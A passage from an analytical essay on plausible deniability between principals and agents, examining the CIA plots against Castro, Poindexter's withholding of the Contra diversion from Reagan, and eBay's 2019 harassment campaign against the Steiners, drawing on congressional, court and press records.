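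The committee held the presidents responsible whether or not they knew of the plots. It reasoned that a president has a duty to find out about his government's major activities and to prevent those he does not want. The duty is stronger if he has reason to believe that such things have happened before or that people are proposing them. So even if subordinates wrongly kept the plots from the presidents, the presidents "should have known".

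This standard is stricter than a rule against wilful blindness, because a president who suspected nothing could still fall short of it. In the payoff model, it would bring q, the chance of blame for an unordered act, close to p, the chance of blame for an ordered one. But although the standard ruled out ignorance as an excuse, it carried no penalty. The committee stressed that it was not a court, and the three presidents it was considering in the Cuba case were dead.

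### The practices the committee condemned

The committee criticised five practices that made it hard to say who had decided what. One was using plausible denial, originally aimed at foreigners, on superiors within the government. The committee thought policymakers become more reckless when they believe nobody will ever learn of their decisions. In its view, the original doctrine had already encouraged the naive belief that the government could conceal its sponsorship of something as large as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

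According to the committee, euphemism could not both tell a senior official too little to make him responsible for an operation and tell him enough to understand what he was approving. Dulles's nod shows how badly that can work. The committee also suspected that some people used euphemisms because they could not bring themselves to say "kill". In 1963, a senior Cuban official who wanted to get rid of Castro was upset when his CIA case officer used the word "assassinate". The officer reported that the Cuban did not object to the act and found "eliminate" acceptable.

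CIA officers also treated approval of a broad programme as approval of particular acts within it. The committee thought an aim as general as "get rid of the Castro regime" was far too broad to count as approval of a specific murder plot.

Helms and Harvey also assumed that authority carried over from one director to the next. They argued that because Dulles had approved the gangster plot, they did not need McCone's permission, at least until the plot was further along. The committee called this "floating authorization" and objected that a new director may judge differently, as McCone said he would have.

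The CIA built a capability for assassination without properly deciding whether to use it. In early 1961 Bissell gave Harvey a project called "executive action", a euphemism for ways of overthrowing or disabling foreign leaders, the most extreme being assassination. Bundy heard about it and raised no objection. Bissell did not take this as approval of the plot already under way against Castro, but he told Harvey that the White House had approved the capability. The committee believed this may have added to the impression that killing was allowed.

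A released Church Committee paper records that Bissell, Harvey and Helms all said the general capability was never used. Harvey's notes, however, indicate that he and Bissell discussed applying the project to Cuba in November 1961, when Bissell asked him to take over the gangster plot. The committee concluded that having such a capability makes its use more likely, and that people may mistake permission to create it for permission to use it.

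### The CIA as the principal

The Cuban who preferred the word "eliminate" had the codename AM/LASH. A Washington Post article later named him as Rolando Cubela, a hero of the revolution who was close to Castro. In his case, the CIA was the principal and had its own use for an agent who acted without an order.

In 1963 a CIA officer cabled headquarters that he had no intention of making "physical elimination" a required mission, but that Cubela might attempt it "on his own initiative". On November 22, the day of Kennedy's assassination, the agency's officers offered Cubela a pen with a hidden needle for injecting poison. The agency delivered arms for him in Cuba the following year.

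The CIA was unwilling to give Cubela a silenced weapon directly, so it put him in touch with the leader of an anti-Castro group without either man knowing that the CIA had arranged the contact. According to a 1965 cable, the leader gave Cubela a silencer.

The CIA's conduct is fairly good evidence that it wanted Cubela to kill Castro and also wanted to be able to disown the killing. It offered Cubela a poison pen, which went beyond tolerating his plans. But it could have said truthfully that it had not required him to kill Castro and that somebody else had supplied the silencer.

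Cubela had asked for a meeting with Robert Kennedy. Desmond Fitzgerald, the head of the CIA's Cuban operations, went instead and planned to introduce himself as Kennedy's personal representative. Helms testified that he had not consulted Kennedy. An agent who claims to represent his principal without consulting him can make the principal look responsible for something he knew nothing about.

### What the denials were worth

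The CIA almost immediately began to lose its ability to hide the plots from outsiders. By October 1960 Giancana was telling friends that Castro would soon be dead, and the FBI reported this to Bissell. Rosselli had quickly worked out that the CIA was behind the cover story. The men meant to protect the CIA now had leverage over it. When Maheu faced prosecution over an illegal wiretap in Las Vegas, Edwards objected that a trial might expose secrets about the Bay of Pigs.

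Castro did not accept American denials either. In August 1975 he gave Senator George McGovern a list of 24 attempts on his life that he blamed on the CIA. The Church Committee documented other CIA plots against him but found no evidence that the agency was involved in any of the 24. The CIA may have had no part in them, but by then that was hard to believe.

The presidents' deniability lasted longer. TIME's *Plots Written in Disappearing Ink* likened responsibility for the attempts to writing in such ink, since the committee could not establish that any president had authorised them. The New York Review of Books, however, printed a diary from June 1975 in which Vice President Rockefeller claimed White House "knowledge and/or approval of all major undertakings". Senator Goldwater said he would not be surprised if Kennedy had known all about the plots.

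President Ford tried to keep the committee's report secret after the CIA's director, William Colby, pressed him to block it. Ford ticked the choice "that no report be published" on an options memorandum, which the National Security Archive (2025) has posted. Senator Church refused, and the committee released the report in November 1975. Three months later, Ford signed an order forbidding government employees to engage in political assassination. The first written ban was an internal CIA directive that Helms issued in 1972.

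Later releases reveal more about how officials approved covert operations than about who ordered the plots. Prados, introducing a collection of declassified CIA records, reports that Dulles tried in June 1961 to have the Special Group approve covert action on its own. That would have moved decisions further from the president but made it easier to identify the officials who took them. Good Authority's *What the JFK assassination files can tell us about the U.S. plot* found few new revelations in a later release of files, even about relations with Cuba. Whether a president ordered Castro's death is probably still an open question.

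## The Iran-Contra affair

In February 1986 John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, approved a plan to pass profits from secret arms sales to rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. He later told Congress that he had been sure Reagan would approve but had deliberately not asked him. The only reason he gave was deniability, whereas Helms and Harvey had given a mixture of reasons for not telling their director about the plots against Castro.

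### The Contras and the Boland Amendments

The rebels, known as the Contras, were fighting the Sandinistas, the left-wing movement that had ruled Nicaragua since 1979. By December 1981 the CIA was using money from Congress to arm, feed and supervise them, according to *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

Congress then restricted this help in a series of laws called the Boland Amendments, after Representative Edward Boland. For fiscal year 1983, Congress banned aid meant to overthrow the Sandinista government, and for 1984 it capped all aid at $24 million. In the spring of 1984, the public learned that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours without properly notifying Congress. That October, Reagan signed a law that cut off all money for the Contras' military operations. Congress allowed humanitarian aid in 1985 and resumed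 military aid in October 1986.

Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul" in the meantime. The task went to the National Security Council staff, who were supposed to advise the president, not run operations. Robert McFarlane was national security adviser until December 1985, when his deputy, Vice Admiral Poindexter, succeeded him. Oliver North, a marine lieutenant colonel, did most of the daily work. He recruited a retired general, Richard Secord, who with his associate Albert Hakim set up a private organisation called the Enterprise. It had its own aircraft, ship, airfield and Swiss bank accounts, and North largely directed it.

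A court later appointed a prosecutor, Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh, to investigate the affair. *President Reagan*, a chapter of his final report, gives these figures for the money that replaced the aid from Congress.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $32 million |
| Taiwan | $2 million |
| Private donors, through accounts North controlled | $1.7 million |
| Profits from arms sales to Iran | about $4 million |

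Much of this money paid for the fighting. In evidence collected by the Tower Commission (1987), a CIA officer in Costa Rica said the private benefactors "only sent lethal stuff". In October 1985 North planned to drop recoilless rifles to two Contra units so they could sink ships carrying arms.

Paying for such attacks is a hostile act against the country attacked, whoever provides the money, and in June 1986 the World Court ruled that American support for the Contras was illegal. Until October 1984, though, the president and Congress had approved that support. After Congress cut off the money, officials who kept the Contras fighting were continuing an attack on Nicaragua that American law no longer allowed the government to fund.

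The arms profits were only about a tenth of the money in the table. They did not start the war or greatly enlarge it, so diverting them was a less dramatic escalation than a new attack would have been. The diversion went further than the earlier fundraising mainly because the money came from selling American government property.

### Missiles for Iran

In the summer of 1985, kidnappers in Lebanon were holding seven Americans. Hezbollah, a militant group with ties to Iran, probably held most of them. Iran was at war with Iraq and badly wanted American missiles, but the United States had an arms embargo against it. Israel offered to sell Iran American-made missiles from its own stock in return for the hostages, and Reagan agreed, although his secretaries of state and defense objected repeatedly.

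Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and one hostage came home. In November it shipped 18 anti-aircraft missiles with the help of a CIA-owned airline, but no hostages came home.

On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a finding that let the United States sell weapons to Iran directly. A finding is the president's formal determination that a covert action is necessary. This one listed three purposes: a more moderate government in Iran, better intelligence, and the release of the hostages together with an end to terrorism. It did not mention the Contras.

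The Enterprise collected payment from Iran, paid the CIA a lower price for the weapons and kept the difference. Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian middleman, told the Tower Commission that North had asked whether Iran would pay $10,000 for each anti-tank missile instead of $6,500. After delivery costs, the difference came to roughly $16 million during 1986. About $4 million of the proceeds went to the Contras, though the Los Angeles Times' *President Apologizes for Iran-Contra Role* put the sum at $3.5 million. The Enterprise kept most of the profit, and North and Poindexter said they had not known this.

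North had started directing money to the Contras before he asked Poindexter. After the November shipment, the Enterprise had more than $800,000 left of the money Israel had advanced for transport, and North told it to spend the remainder on the Contras. Poindexter testified that he first heard of the idea in February 1986.

### Why Poindexter did not ask

Poindexter testified in July 1987 under a grant of immunity, so prosecutors could not use his testimony against him. The excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings* show how he reached his decision.

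Poindexter said Reagan's policy on the Contras had been the same since 1981, whatever Congress did. Reagan knew that foreign governments and private donors were supporting them, and as North described the plan, the profits from Iran seemed to Poindexter to be the same kind of support. The need was also urgent, because humanitarian aid would run out at the end of March while the administration was still working on a request to Congress for $100 million. The Contras needed "bridge financing" in the meantime. Poindexter also thought Reagan had given him enough authority to approve the plan himself.

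Poindexter had worked in the White House for five and a half years, the last three of them close to Reagan, so he had unusually good grounds for guessing what Reagan wanted. He concluded that Reagan would approve of the money going to the Contras, and also that Reagan would be better off not knowing about it. He could support the first conclusion with many conversations about the Contras, but he cited nothing Reagan had ever said for the second, only his own view that protecting the leader from political embarrassment was part of a staff's job.

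Arthur Liman, the Senate committee's chief counsel, asked whether Reagan should have had the choice, given how much the plan could hurt him. According to the transcript published by Brown University, Poindexter answered that the thought "didn't cross my mind at the time". He added that he would very likely have told Reagan if Reagan had asked.

If Poindexter was as certain of Reagan's approval as he said, asking would not have endangered the plan, and his silence only protected the president's deniability. If he was less certain, his silence also prevented Reagan from saying no. We cannot tell from his testimony which is true. At Poindexter's trial in 1990, Reagan said he would not have approved the diversion, but this is weak evidence too, since the alternative was to say he would have approved something Congress had condemned.

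Poindexter had earlier given a different account. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, told the Tower Commission that when he asked Poindexter about the diversion on November 24, 1986, Poindexter said he had sensed something bad was going on but had not looked into it because "I really didn't want to know". In that version he was wilfully blind to what his subordinate was doing. Eight months later he said he had personally approved the diversion. The later account is more believable on this point because he was accepting blame that he had avoided in the earlier one.

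### North thought he had approval

North testified that he sought the president's approval for the diversion. He said he sent Poindexter five or six memos about it because he thought the projects it paid for "ought to have the authority of the President behind them". According to Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit*, each memo recommended briefing Reagan and asking for his approval. Poindexter said he could not recall receiving the memos and would not have raised the matter with Reagan even if he had received them.

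North, who moved the money, assumed that Reagan had approved each diversion. His immediate superior, Poindexter, knew that Reagan had not. North testified that he learned this only on November 21, 1986, when Poindexter told him the president had never known about the diversions. The Church Committee had found an interagency committee acting as a "circuit breaker", and Poindexter filled that role by himself.

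While Poindexter kept Reagan's name away from the diversion, North used the president's name freely. He told Secord that he had discussed the diversion with the president, and later testified that he had invented the conversation to improve Secord's morale. He also told Iranian negotiators about private talks with Reagan at Camp David, which Reagan called an "absolute fiction". Ambassadors, CIA experts and military officers readily helped North when he asked. The Independent Counsel concluded that they must have had the impression, rightly or wrongly, that the president tacitly supported him.

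### What Reagan had asked for

Reagan's "body and soul" instruction was general. He later told a grand jury in writing that his instructions about the Contras were usually general and that he did not recall approving specific actions. In a televised address in March 1987 (transcribed by American Rhetoric), he said he worked by finding the right people for a job and letting them "go to it". Poindexter managed North in much the same way. He said he gave capable people objectives and broad authority, required general reports and did not supervise the details. North therefore received Reagan's open-ended instruction through a superior who also left the details to him.

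Reagan said he had also told his advisers to stay within the law, including the Boland Amendment. Walsh's office thought this left them with two almost incompatible aims. They still had some room to pursue both, because in 1984 the attorney general had advised that officials could discuss aid to the Contras with other governments, as long as those governments used their own money and the United States promised nothing in return. The staff could also have waited for Congress to change its mind, though the Contras might have fallen apart by then.

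In the café example, Reagan resembles an owner who tells his manager to get the lunch customers back and to do nothing illegal. Because of that second instruction, the diversion falls somewhere between filling in a general instruction and acting against the principal's wishes, depending partly on whether it was illegal. The majority on the congressional committees believed that the diversion violated the Boland Amendment and misused government funds. The Republican minority considered ownership of the money a close question, and Poindexter testified that North had told him the plan was legal.

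### Whether he knew, and whether he wanted it

None of the inquiries found direct evidence that Reagan knew about the diversion. They disagreed about how much that meant.

The Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed in December 1986, reported in February 1987 that it had found no evidence to contradict his denial. But the people most likely to know, Poindexter, North and Secord, had refused to appear before it. Reagan declined to use his powers as commander in chief to order Poindexter and North, who were still serving officers, to appear.

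The congressional committees did hear Poindexter and North. Three Republican senators and all the Democrats signed the majority report of November 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*. The majority accepted that the record did not show Reagan knew, but held him responsible anyway. In the majority's view, he had "created or at least tolerated" an environment in which his staff felt certain they were carrying out his policies, and if he did not know what his advisers were doing, he should have.

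The majority also had doubts about the testimony. North had told the committees that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had proposed a "fall guy" plan in which North would take the blame for the Contra operation and the diversion, and Poindexter would join him if necessary. Casey had died in May 1987 and could not respond. The committees wrote that they could not be sure whether they had heard the whole truth or had watched the plan being carried out.

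Cheney, Broomfield and colleagues objected strongly in *Minority Report*, calling the affair "mistakes in judgment" and nothing more. They thought the evidence showed that Reagan had not known, and noted that his diaries and the testimony of North, Meese, Regan and others supported Poindexter in different ways. They also argued that anyone can cast doubt on any conclusion by wondering what was in the documents that North shredded.

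That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the shredded papers included memos that asked for the president's approval of the diversion and could have shown whether he had seen them. The supporting testimony is stronger evidence, although it mostly shows that nobody recalled telling Reagan and that he seemed shocked when Attorney General Edwin Meese told him on November 24.

Walsh's office was more suspicious, and doubted that Reagan would have put up with Iran's repeated broken promises in 1986 unless he had known that the sales were sustaining the Contras. A simpler explanation is that he was desperate to free the hostages. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned him in December 1985 that the sales might be illegal, Reagan replied that he could explain to the American people why he had broken a statute, but not why he had let the hostages die. Walsh's office could not prove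 that he knew of the diversion.

The evidence is much stronger that Reagan wanted the Contras funded and Congress not told. In 1984 he welcomed the news that the Saudis would give the Contras $1 million a month. A year later the Saudi king doubled the sum, and McFarlane recalled that Reagan told him not to share the news. At a 1984 meeting about asking other countries for money, Reagan joked that if the story leaked, they would all be "hanging by our thumbs" in front of the White House.

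Reagan may also have avoided asking some obvious questions. He knew the Saudi money had run out but the Contras were still growing. Alan Fiers, who headed the CIA's Central American Task Force, remembered Reagan asking in May 1986 whether some of "Ollie's people" could help out. The official minutes record a more innocent question about private groups that paid for advertisements. In January 1987 Reagan told the Tower Commission he had not known that the National Security Council's staff was helping the Contras. Four months later he told newspaper editors that he had been "very definitely involved" in decisions on supporting them, and that it had been his idea to begin with.

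But Reagan's conduct over Iran counts against the idea that he preferred not to be asked. Selling missiles to Iran was at least as politically risky as diverting the profits, and he made that decision himself, against the advice of two senior cabinet members. McFarlane recalled him saying that he would take "all the heat for that". A president who preferred not to know about risky decisions could have left this one to his staff.

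Reagan probably wanted the result and the secrecy, but nobody has shown that he wanted to be kept ignorant. Poindexter provided both the deniability and the money for the Contras without being asked.

Reagan's treatment of Poindexter afterwards was mixed. He removed Poindexter and North from the staff as soon as the diversion came to light, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he told aides there would be "no more free-lancing". Yet Poindexter recalled that Reagan expressed great regret at his resignation and said it was in the tradition of a naval officer accepting responsibility (White House news summary, Reagan Library, 1987). In April 1987 Reagan called him "an honorable man" who perhaps thought he was being protective (Los Angeles Times, *Was 'Protective': Poindexter 'Honorable,' Reagan Says*, 1987). This may have been gratitude, ordinary kindness to a former colleague, or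 prudence, since Poindexter had not yet testified in public.

### When Poindexter faced trial

Reagan's denial depended on Poindexter's willingness to support it, because nobody else could have testified directly that Poindexter had told Reagan. Poindexter testified to Congress under immunity that "the buck stops here with me". The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that many people took this as the final word on whether Reagan had known.

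By 1990 Poindexter faced five felony charges, and his lawyers tried to convince the jury that Reagan had approved his actions, including those behind the charges. Poindexter declined to testify and called Reagan as a witness instead, according to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*.

Poindexter's defence did not formally contradict what he had told Congress. Prosecutors had dropped the conspiracy charge based on the diversion because of problems with classified information, so the trial was about deceiving and obstructing Congress. He could have kept the diversion from Reagan and still have had Reagan's approval for misleading Congress. But when he was at risk of going to prison, he claimed that approval and so no longer took all the blame.

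Reagan gave seven hours of videotaped testimony and tried to help Poindexter. When shown letters in which Poindexter had misled Congress about North's activities, Reagan said he agreed with them completely and might have used some profanity himself. Under cross-examination, he said he would not have authorised false statements and did not think anyone had made any. He also doubted that a diversion had taken place. When a lawyer asked whether Poindexter should have told him about it, Reagan said yes, "unless maybe he thought he was protecting me from something".

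In April 1990 the jury convicted Poindexter on all five counts, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. In November 1991 an appeals court overturned the convictions by two votes to one, mainly because his immunised testimony to Congress, which had helped Reagan, might have influenced witnesses at the trial. North, for instance, had claimed that he could no longer separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter say, though the trial judge did not believe him. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

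North's case ended similarly. A jury convicted him of three felonies in May 1989, an appeals court set the verdict aside in 1990 because of his immunised testimony, and the prosecution dropped the case a year later.

On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned six people involved in the affair. One of them, Weinberger, was due to stand trial twelve days later on charges that included perjury. Another, Elliott Abrams, had been the State Department official responsible for the region and had pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. He had told investigators that he was "careful not to ask North lots of questions". Poindexter and North lost their White House jobs and spent years in court, but neither went to prison.

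### What the denial was worth

Reagan's approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 63 percent in late October 1986 to 47 percent in early December, but was back at about 63 percent by the time he left office. It is hard to tell from these figures how much deniability protected him. The arms sales became public three weeks before the diversion of money to the Contras, and he could not plausibly disown the sales because he had authorised them. Some of the fall would have happened without the diversion.

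The denial protected Reagan better legally than politically. Walsh's office decided that it could not prove he had known of his subordinates' crimes, and Congress never impeached him. In the payoff model, his chance of legal blame for an act he had not ordered was close to zero, while his chance of political blame was much higher. The committees blamed him for the environment his staff worked in, and they could do so without proving what he knew.

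Denying the operation did almost nothing to hide it outside the United States. North testified that the press in Nicaragua, Cuba and the Soviet Union knew about it. The committees concluded that the secrecy was meant to keep Congress from learning that the staff was evading the Boland Amendment.

Reagan's ignorance of the operation gave him deniability, but it also led him to make a false denial that damaged his credibility. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's supply planes and captured a crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. Poindexter told Reagan that the government had no connection with the flight, and Reagan repeated this false claim to reporters.

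### Hamilton's objection

Representative Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee, told Poindexter, "You locked the President himself out of the process." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Members Scold Poindexter*, Hamilton said that Reagan apparently had not known that Poindexter was making some of the most important decisions of his presidency. Michael DeWine, a conservative Republican who often disagreed with Hamilton, told Poindexter that he had taken the best player out of the game, because the question was political and Reagan was the best politician of his generation.

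Poindexter argued that he had only implemented a policy Reagan had already chosen. Presidents have to delegate and aren't expected to approve every payment. But Poindexter also said he kept the diversion from Reagan because he knew it was politically explosive. An official cannot easily argue that a decision is too minor to take to the president and also so dangerous that the president must be able to disown it.

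Hamilton's objection holds even if Poindexter guessed correctly, because voters had elected Reagan and could hold him to account for his decisions, but they had no such power over Poindexter. Reagan made a similar point in an August 1987 address (Reagan Library, 1987), when it was also the most convenient thing for him to say. He said that "no President should ever be protected from the truth" and that he had had the right and the obligation to make his own decision.

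The judge at Poindexter's trial said that Poindexter and his associates had defeated the Boland Amendment on their own, which the president had been unwilling or unable to do. Even if the president had known about the diversion and approved it, he would have had no right to overrule in secret a law passed by Congress.

### The law on findings

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of ignorance with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which barred the CIA from carrying out covert operations abroad unless the president found each one important to national security. A president who has made such a finding cannot easily claim that he knew nothing about the operation. A 1980 law required the government to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed.

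Reagan administration officials got around these rules. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment applied to the CIA, so North ran the Contra operation from the National Security Council staff, with private contractors. Reagan's orders, which carried no criminal penalty, required him to approve other agencies' covert actions in writing, but nobody asked him for a finding on North's operation.

Government lawyers classified the council's staff differently under different laws. Meese argued that it was not an "intelligence agency", so the Boland Amendment did not restrict it. A lawyer in his department argued that it clearly was one under another law, and that this made the first Israeli arms shipments legal.

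The November 1985 shipment was harder to defend because the CIA had helped with it and no finding existed. CIA officials insisted on one, and on December 5 Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the agency's help. It described a plain exchange of arms for hostages. Almost a year later, when Meese's staff was about to examine the files, Poindexter tore up the finding because he thought it would embarrass the president. Because no signed copy remained, the same Justice Department lawyer proposed that Reagan's spoken approval before the shipment had been an "oral finding", which would have satisfied the law.

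Reagan also kept the January 1986 finding from Congress. The law let a president delay notice of a covert action if he informed the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion". The administration claimed that notice would not be timely until the hostages were safe.

Congress changed the rules in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991, which Bush signed in August 1991. Findings must now be in writing. If an emergency leaves no time for that, officials must record the president's decision at once and produce a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve past actions, so a document like the one Poindexter tore up would have no legal effect. The rules cover every part of the government, including the National Security Council staff. A finding must also say whether people outside the government will pay for the operation or take part in it, and it cannot authorise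 a breach of the Constitution or any statute.

The 1991 law makes it harder for a president to approve a covert action without leaving a trace, but it does less to stop an adviser who never asks for approval. Poindexter avoided seeking a finding for the diversion because it would have tied Reagan to the decision. Under the new law, an adviser who did the same would be running an unlawful covert action, but the president could still truthfully say that nobody had told him.

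## The eBay harassment campaign of 2019

In August 2019, members of eBay's security team sent live cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask to Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts. The Steiners ran EcommerceBytes, a website and newsletter that had covered eBay and its competitors since 1999. eBay's chief executive had texted a colleague about taking Ina Steiner "down", but his spokesman later said he knew nothing of what the security team did. A similar denial protected Reagan fairly well in law after the Iran-Contra diversion, for which nobody could prosecute the United States government. Companies can be prosecuted, however, and prosecutors charged eBay in January 2024.

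Much of the evidence comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with eBay. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company meets certain conditions. eBay admitted that the attached statement of facts was true. Its current chief executive and finance chief signed for the company. The executives involved in 2019 did not sign, so the agreement contains no admissions by them.

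The agreement gives the 2019 executives' titles but not their names. They were Devin Wenig, the chief executive; Steve Wymer, the chief communications officer; and Wendy Jones, who ran global operations. Jim Baugh, the head of security, reported to Jones.

### What the executives wrote

Steiner's reporting had annoyed eBay's management for some time. In March 2019, when Wymer heard that she had ignored a correction, he wrote, "I want to blow her site up." In April, after she covered Wenig's pay, Wymer told Wenig that "we are going to crush this lady". Ten days later, Wenig was unhappy about an article in the Wall Street Journal and replied to Wymer that the Journal was "next on the list" after Steiner.

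Around the same time, Baugh told his analysts that they would write Steiner an anonymous threatening letter to stop her criticising eBay, but they never sent it. Nothing in the statement of facts connects an executive to the letter, so intimidating her may have been Baugh's own idea.

On May 21, Steiner reported that Wenig had commissioned a copy of a New York pub on eBay's campus. Ten days later, Jones told Wymer that Baugh had come to her with some ideas and that she had told him to "stand down and leave it alone". Wymer answered that she was being too kind, that Baugh should advise him, and that Steiner "needs to be crushed". Jones replied that if Wymer wanted Baugh to proceed, he could tell Baugh so, and Wymer sent a thumbs-up.

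A week after that exchange, Baugh sent Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on his team, to watch the Steiners. Gilbert scrawled the pseudonym of another eBay critic on their fence.

eBay also had the equivalent of the café's flyers. A public relations consultant whom Wymer had contacted suggested promoting friendlier articles so that EcommerceBytes would sink in search results, or closing the Steiners' eBay accounts for breaking the company's terms. eBay did neither.

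On August 1, Steiner wrote about eBay's lawsuit against Amazon. Half an hour later, Wenig texted Wymer, "If we are ever going to take her down..now is the time." Wymer answered "On it" and passed the message to Baugh, adding "I want her DONE". Baugh promised to start a "plan B", and Wymer said he would "embrace managing any bad fall out". On August 7, Baugh asked whether it would suit Wymer if he could "neutralize" the website within two weeks. Wymer replied, "I want to see ashes. As long as it takes. Whatever it takes."

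None of the executives' quoted messages mentions insects, threats or following anyone. "Whatever it takes" is an instruction with almost no limits, similar to the one Helms said he had been given about Castro. Wymer's offer to manage the fallout could mean that he expected something improper, but handling bad publicity was also his job, and even a lawful attack on a journalist can cause a lot of it.

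### How the security team understood it

Baugh shared Wymer's messages with his team. On August 11, he told David Harville, another security manager, "I've been ordered to find and destroy". Harville replied that he was deleting the text.

Baugh later testified in the Steiners' civil suit that he would not have pursued them without executive "input" (Manganis, 2025, *EBay, Former Execs Must Face Bulk Of Harassment Case*). By then he had a reason to blame his superiors, because the Steiners had agreed to drop claims of about $200 million against him in return for his testimony (Morton, *eBay, Ex-Execs Face Trial In Cyberstalking Scandal*). His text to Harville is better evidence because he wrote it before the police were involved. But he was trying to get Harville to join a risky trip and may have exaggerated his orders, much as North invented a conversation with Reagan to encourage Secord.

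The timing also suggests that the "ashes" message was not the order that started the campaign. Baugh's team had met the day before to plan deliveries that would distract the Steiners from publishing. Wymer's reply may have encouraged them to continue, but they had already chosen the method.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced* describes a campaign in three parts. First, the team sent the Steiners deliveries that included live spiders and a book on surviving the death of a spouse, and had pornographic magazines sent to their neighbours in David Steiner's name. Second, the team sent increasingly threatening Twitter messages and then published the couple's address. Third, Gilbert would offer eBay's help against the harassment, in the hope that the Steiners would feel grateful to the company. The team called this the "White Knight Strategy".

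The third part was surveillance. On August 15, Baugh, Harville and an analyst named Veronica Zea flew to Boston and tried to put a GPS tracker on the Steiners' car, but the car was locked in the garage. Harville bought tools to break in. The next day they followed David Steiner around Natick until he noticed them. The police traced a rental car to the team.

The team had prepared for getting caught. Baugh had told an analyst to "make it up" when writing a report claiming that the Steiners had threatened eBay and its chief executive.

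### The company's inquiry and the executives' denials

eBay's general counsel announced an internal investigation on August 22, after the Natick police had asked the company for help. Baugh told the investigators that his team had nothing to do with the deliveries. Harville claimed that he had gone to Boston for a conference. They and several colleagues deleted messages from their phones.

On August 23, Baugh texted Wymer that his team had run "an Op on our friend in Boston", insisted that nothing illegal had happened, and asked for "top cover". The two then spoke by phone for about ten minutes. When investigators copied Wymer's phones a week later, that text and his other August messages with Baugh about Steiner were missing. eBay and the prosecutors concluded that the messages had been deleted at some point, but did not say by whom.

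Baugh's text reads as if Wymer did not yet know about the trip, which helps Wymer. It also shows that Baugh thought Wymer might protect him. Neither point is strong evidence, since Baugh was lying to almost everyone that week.

eBay gave prosecutors evidence from its investigation that they had not known about, and it dismissed Wymer. The agreement contains no conclusion from the investigation about what Wenig knew.

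Wenig's spokesman has said that he had "absolutely zero knowledge" of what the employees did, according to Insurance Journal (2024). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that his lawyers said people had misunderstood his message and that he had meant only lawful action. That reading of his text is plausible, since executives talk about taking critics down without meaning anything illegal.

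All three executives contested the Steiners' lawsuit. They argued that the claims against them rested largely on a letter Baugh wrote for his sentencing, which they considered inadmissible hearsay. According to Morton, they also wanted to investigate Baugh's alleged past in the CIA to show that he had hidden it when eBay hired him. The judge refused to allow this. If the executives did not know his background, they would be less responsible under Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, because giving him the problem would have seemed less likely to lead to a crime.

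### What happened to each of them

| Who | Criminal case | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Baugh, head of security | 57 months in prison | |
| David Harville, director | 24 months in prison | |
| Philip Cooke, manager | 18 months in prison, then 12 months of home confinement | |
| Stephanie Popp, manager | 12 months in prison | |
| Stephanie Stockwell, manager | One year of home confinement | |
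| Veronica Zea, contractor | One year of home confinement | |
| Brian Gilbert, manager | Time served, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine | |
| Devin Wenig, chief executive | No charges | Resigned with over $40 million in severance; later $2 million to the Steiners and $1 million to charity |
| Steve Wymer, communications chief | No charges | Dismissed; later $50,000 to the Steiners |
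| Wendy Jones, operations chief | No charges | Later $500,000 to the Steiners |
| eBay | $3 million penalty and three years under an outside monitor | $46.15 million to the Steiners and $6 million to charity |

All seven members of the security team pleaded guilty. The courts sentenced them between July 2021 and July 2024.

The acting US attorney, Joshua Levy, said his office had "left no stone unturned" to hold accountable everyone who engaged in criminal conduct. The lack of charges against Wenig, Wymer and Jones may therefore mean only that prosecutors could not prove a crime, but one would also expect no charges if the three knew nothing.

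Prosecutors criticised how eBay treated Wenig. When he left in September 2019, the company attributed his departure to "a number of considerations" and praised him as "a tireless advocate for driving improvement in the business". It did not publicly reprimand him for his remarks about the Steiners or for the culture he had overseen. He left with more than thirteen times the criminal penalty eBay later paid, but the severance was contractual, so it does not show that the board approved of the harassment.

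### The civil suit

In 2021, the Steiners sued eBay, the three executives, the security team and the contractor that had supplied Zea. At one point they sought about $700 million. In November 2024, Judge Patti Saris ruled that they could pursue punitive damages from eBay on some of their claims, according to *EBay Must Face Punitive Damages For Some Stalking Claims* (Scharf, 2024).

In August 2025, Saris let most of the case go to trial. Manganis reports that Saris thought Wenig's "troubling language" could reasonably be read as encouraging Baugh's operation, and that the record "brims" with evidence that a jury might take to show Wymer directing, encouraging or sanctioning it. Saris also thought jurors might infer Jones's involvement from an early statement to Baugh to deal with the issue "off the radar", although Jones might be able to argue that Massachusetts does not recognise wilful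 blindness in civil cases.

Saris ruled on what a jury could reasonably find, but no jury heard the case. The parties reached a tentative settlement in February 2026, shortly before the trial was due to start, but could not finalise it. In June the Steiners asked the court to reopen the suit. In July the parties reached a settlement that ended it, as Willingham (2026) reports in *eBay will pay nearly $50 million*.

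The Steiners received $48.7 million, and another $7 million went to charity. They are free to discuss the case. The settlement also required a statement from eBay, which *EcommerceBytes Publishers Settle Lawsuit with eBay* (Steiner, 2026) reproduces. In it, eBay condemned the employees who had pleaded guilty but acknowledged only an "unprofessional tone in internal communications" on the part of the three executives.

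### Protecting an executive and protecting a firm

eBay could not escape the criminal charges by showing that its leaders had not ordered the harassment. In the agreement, the company accepted that it was responsible under US law for what its officers, employees and agents had done. A firm generally answers for acts its staff commit as part of their employment, even if no individual executive is liable.

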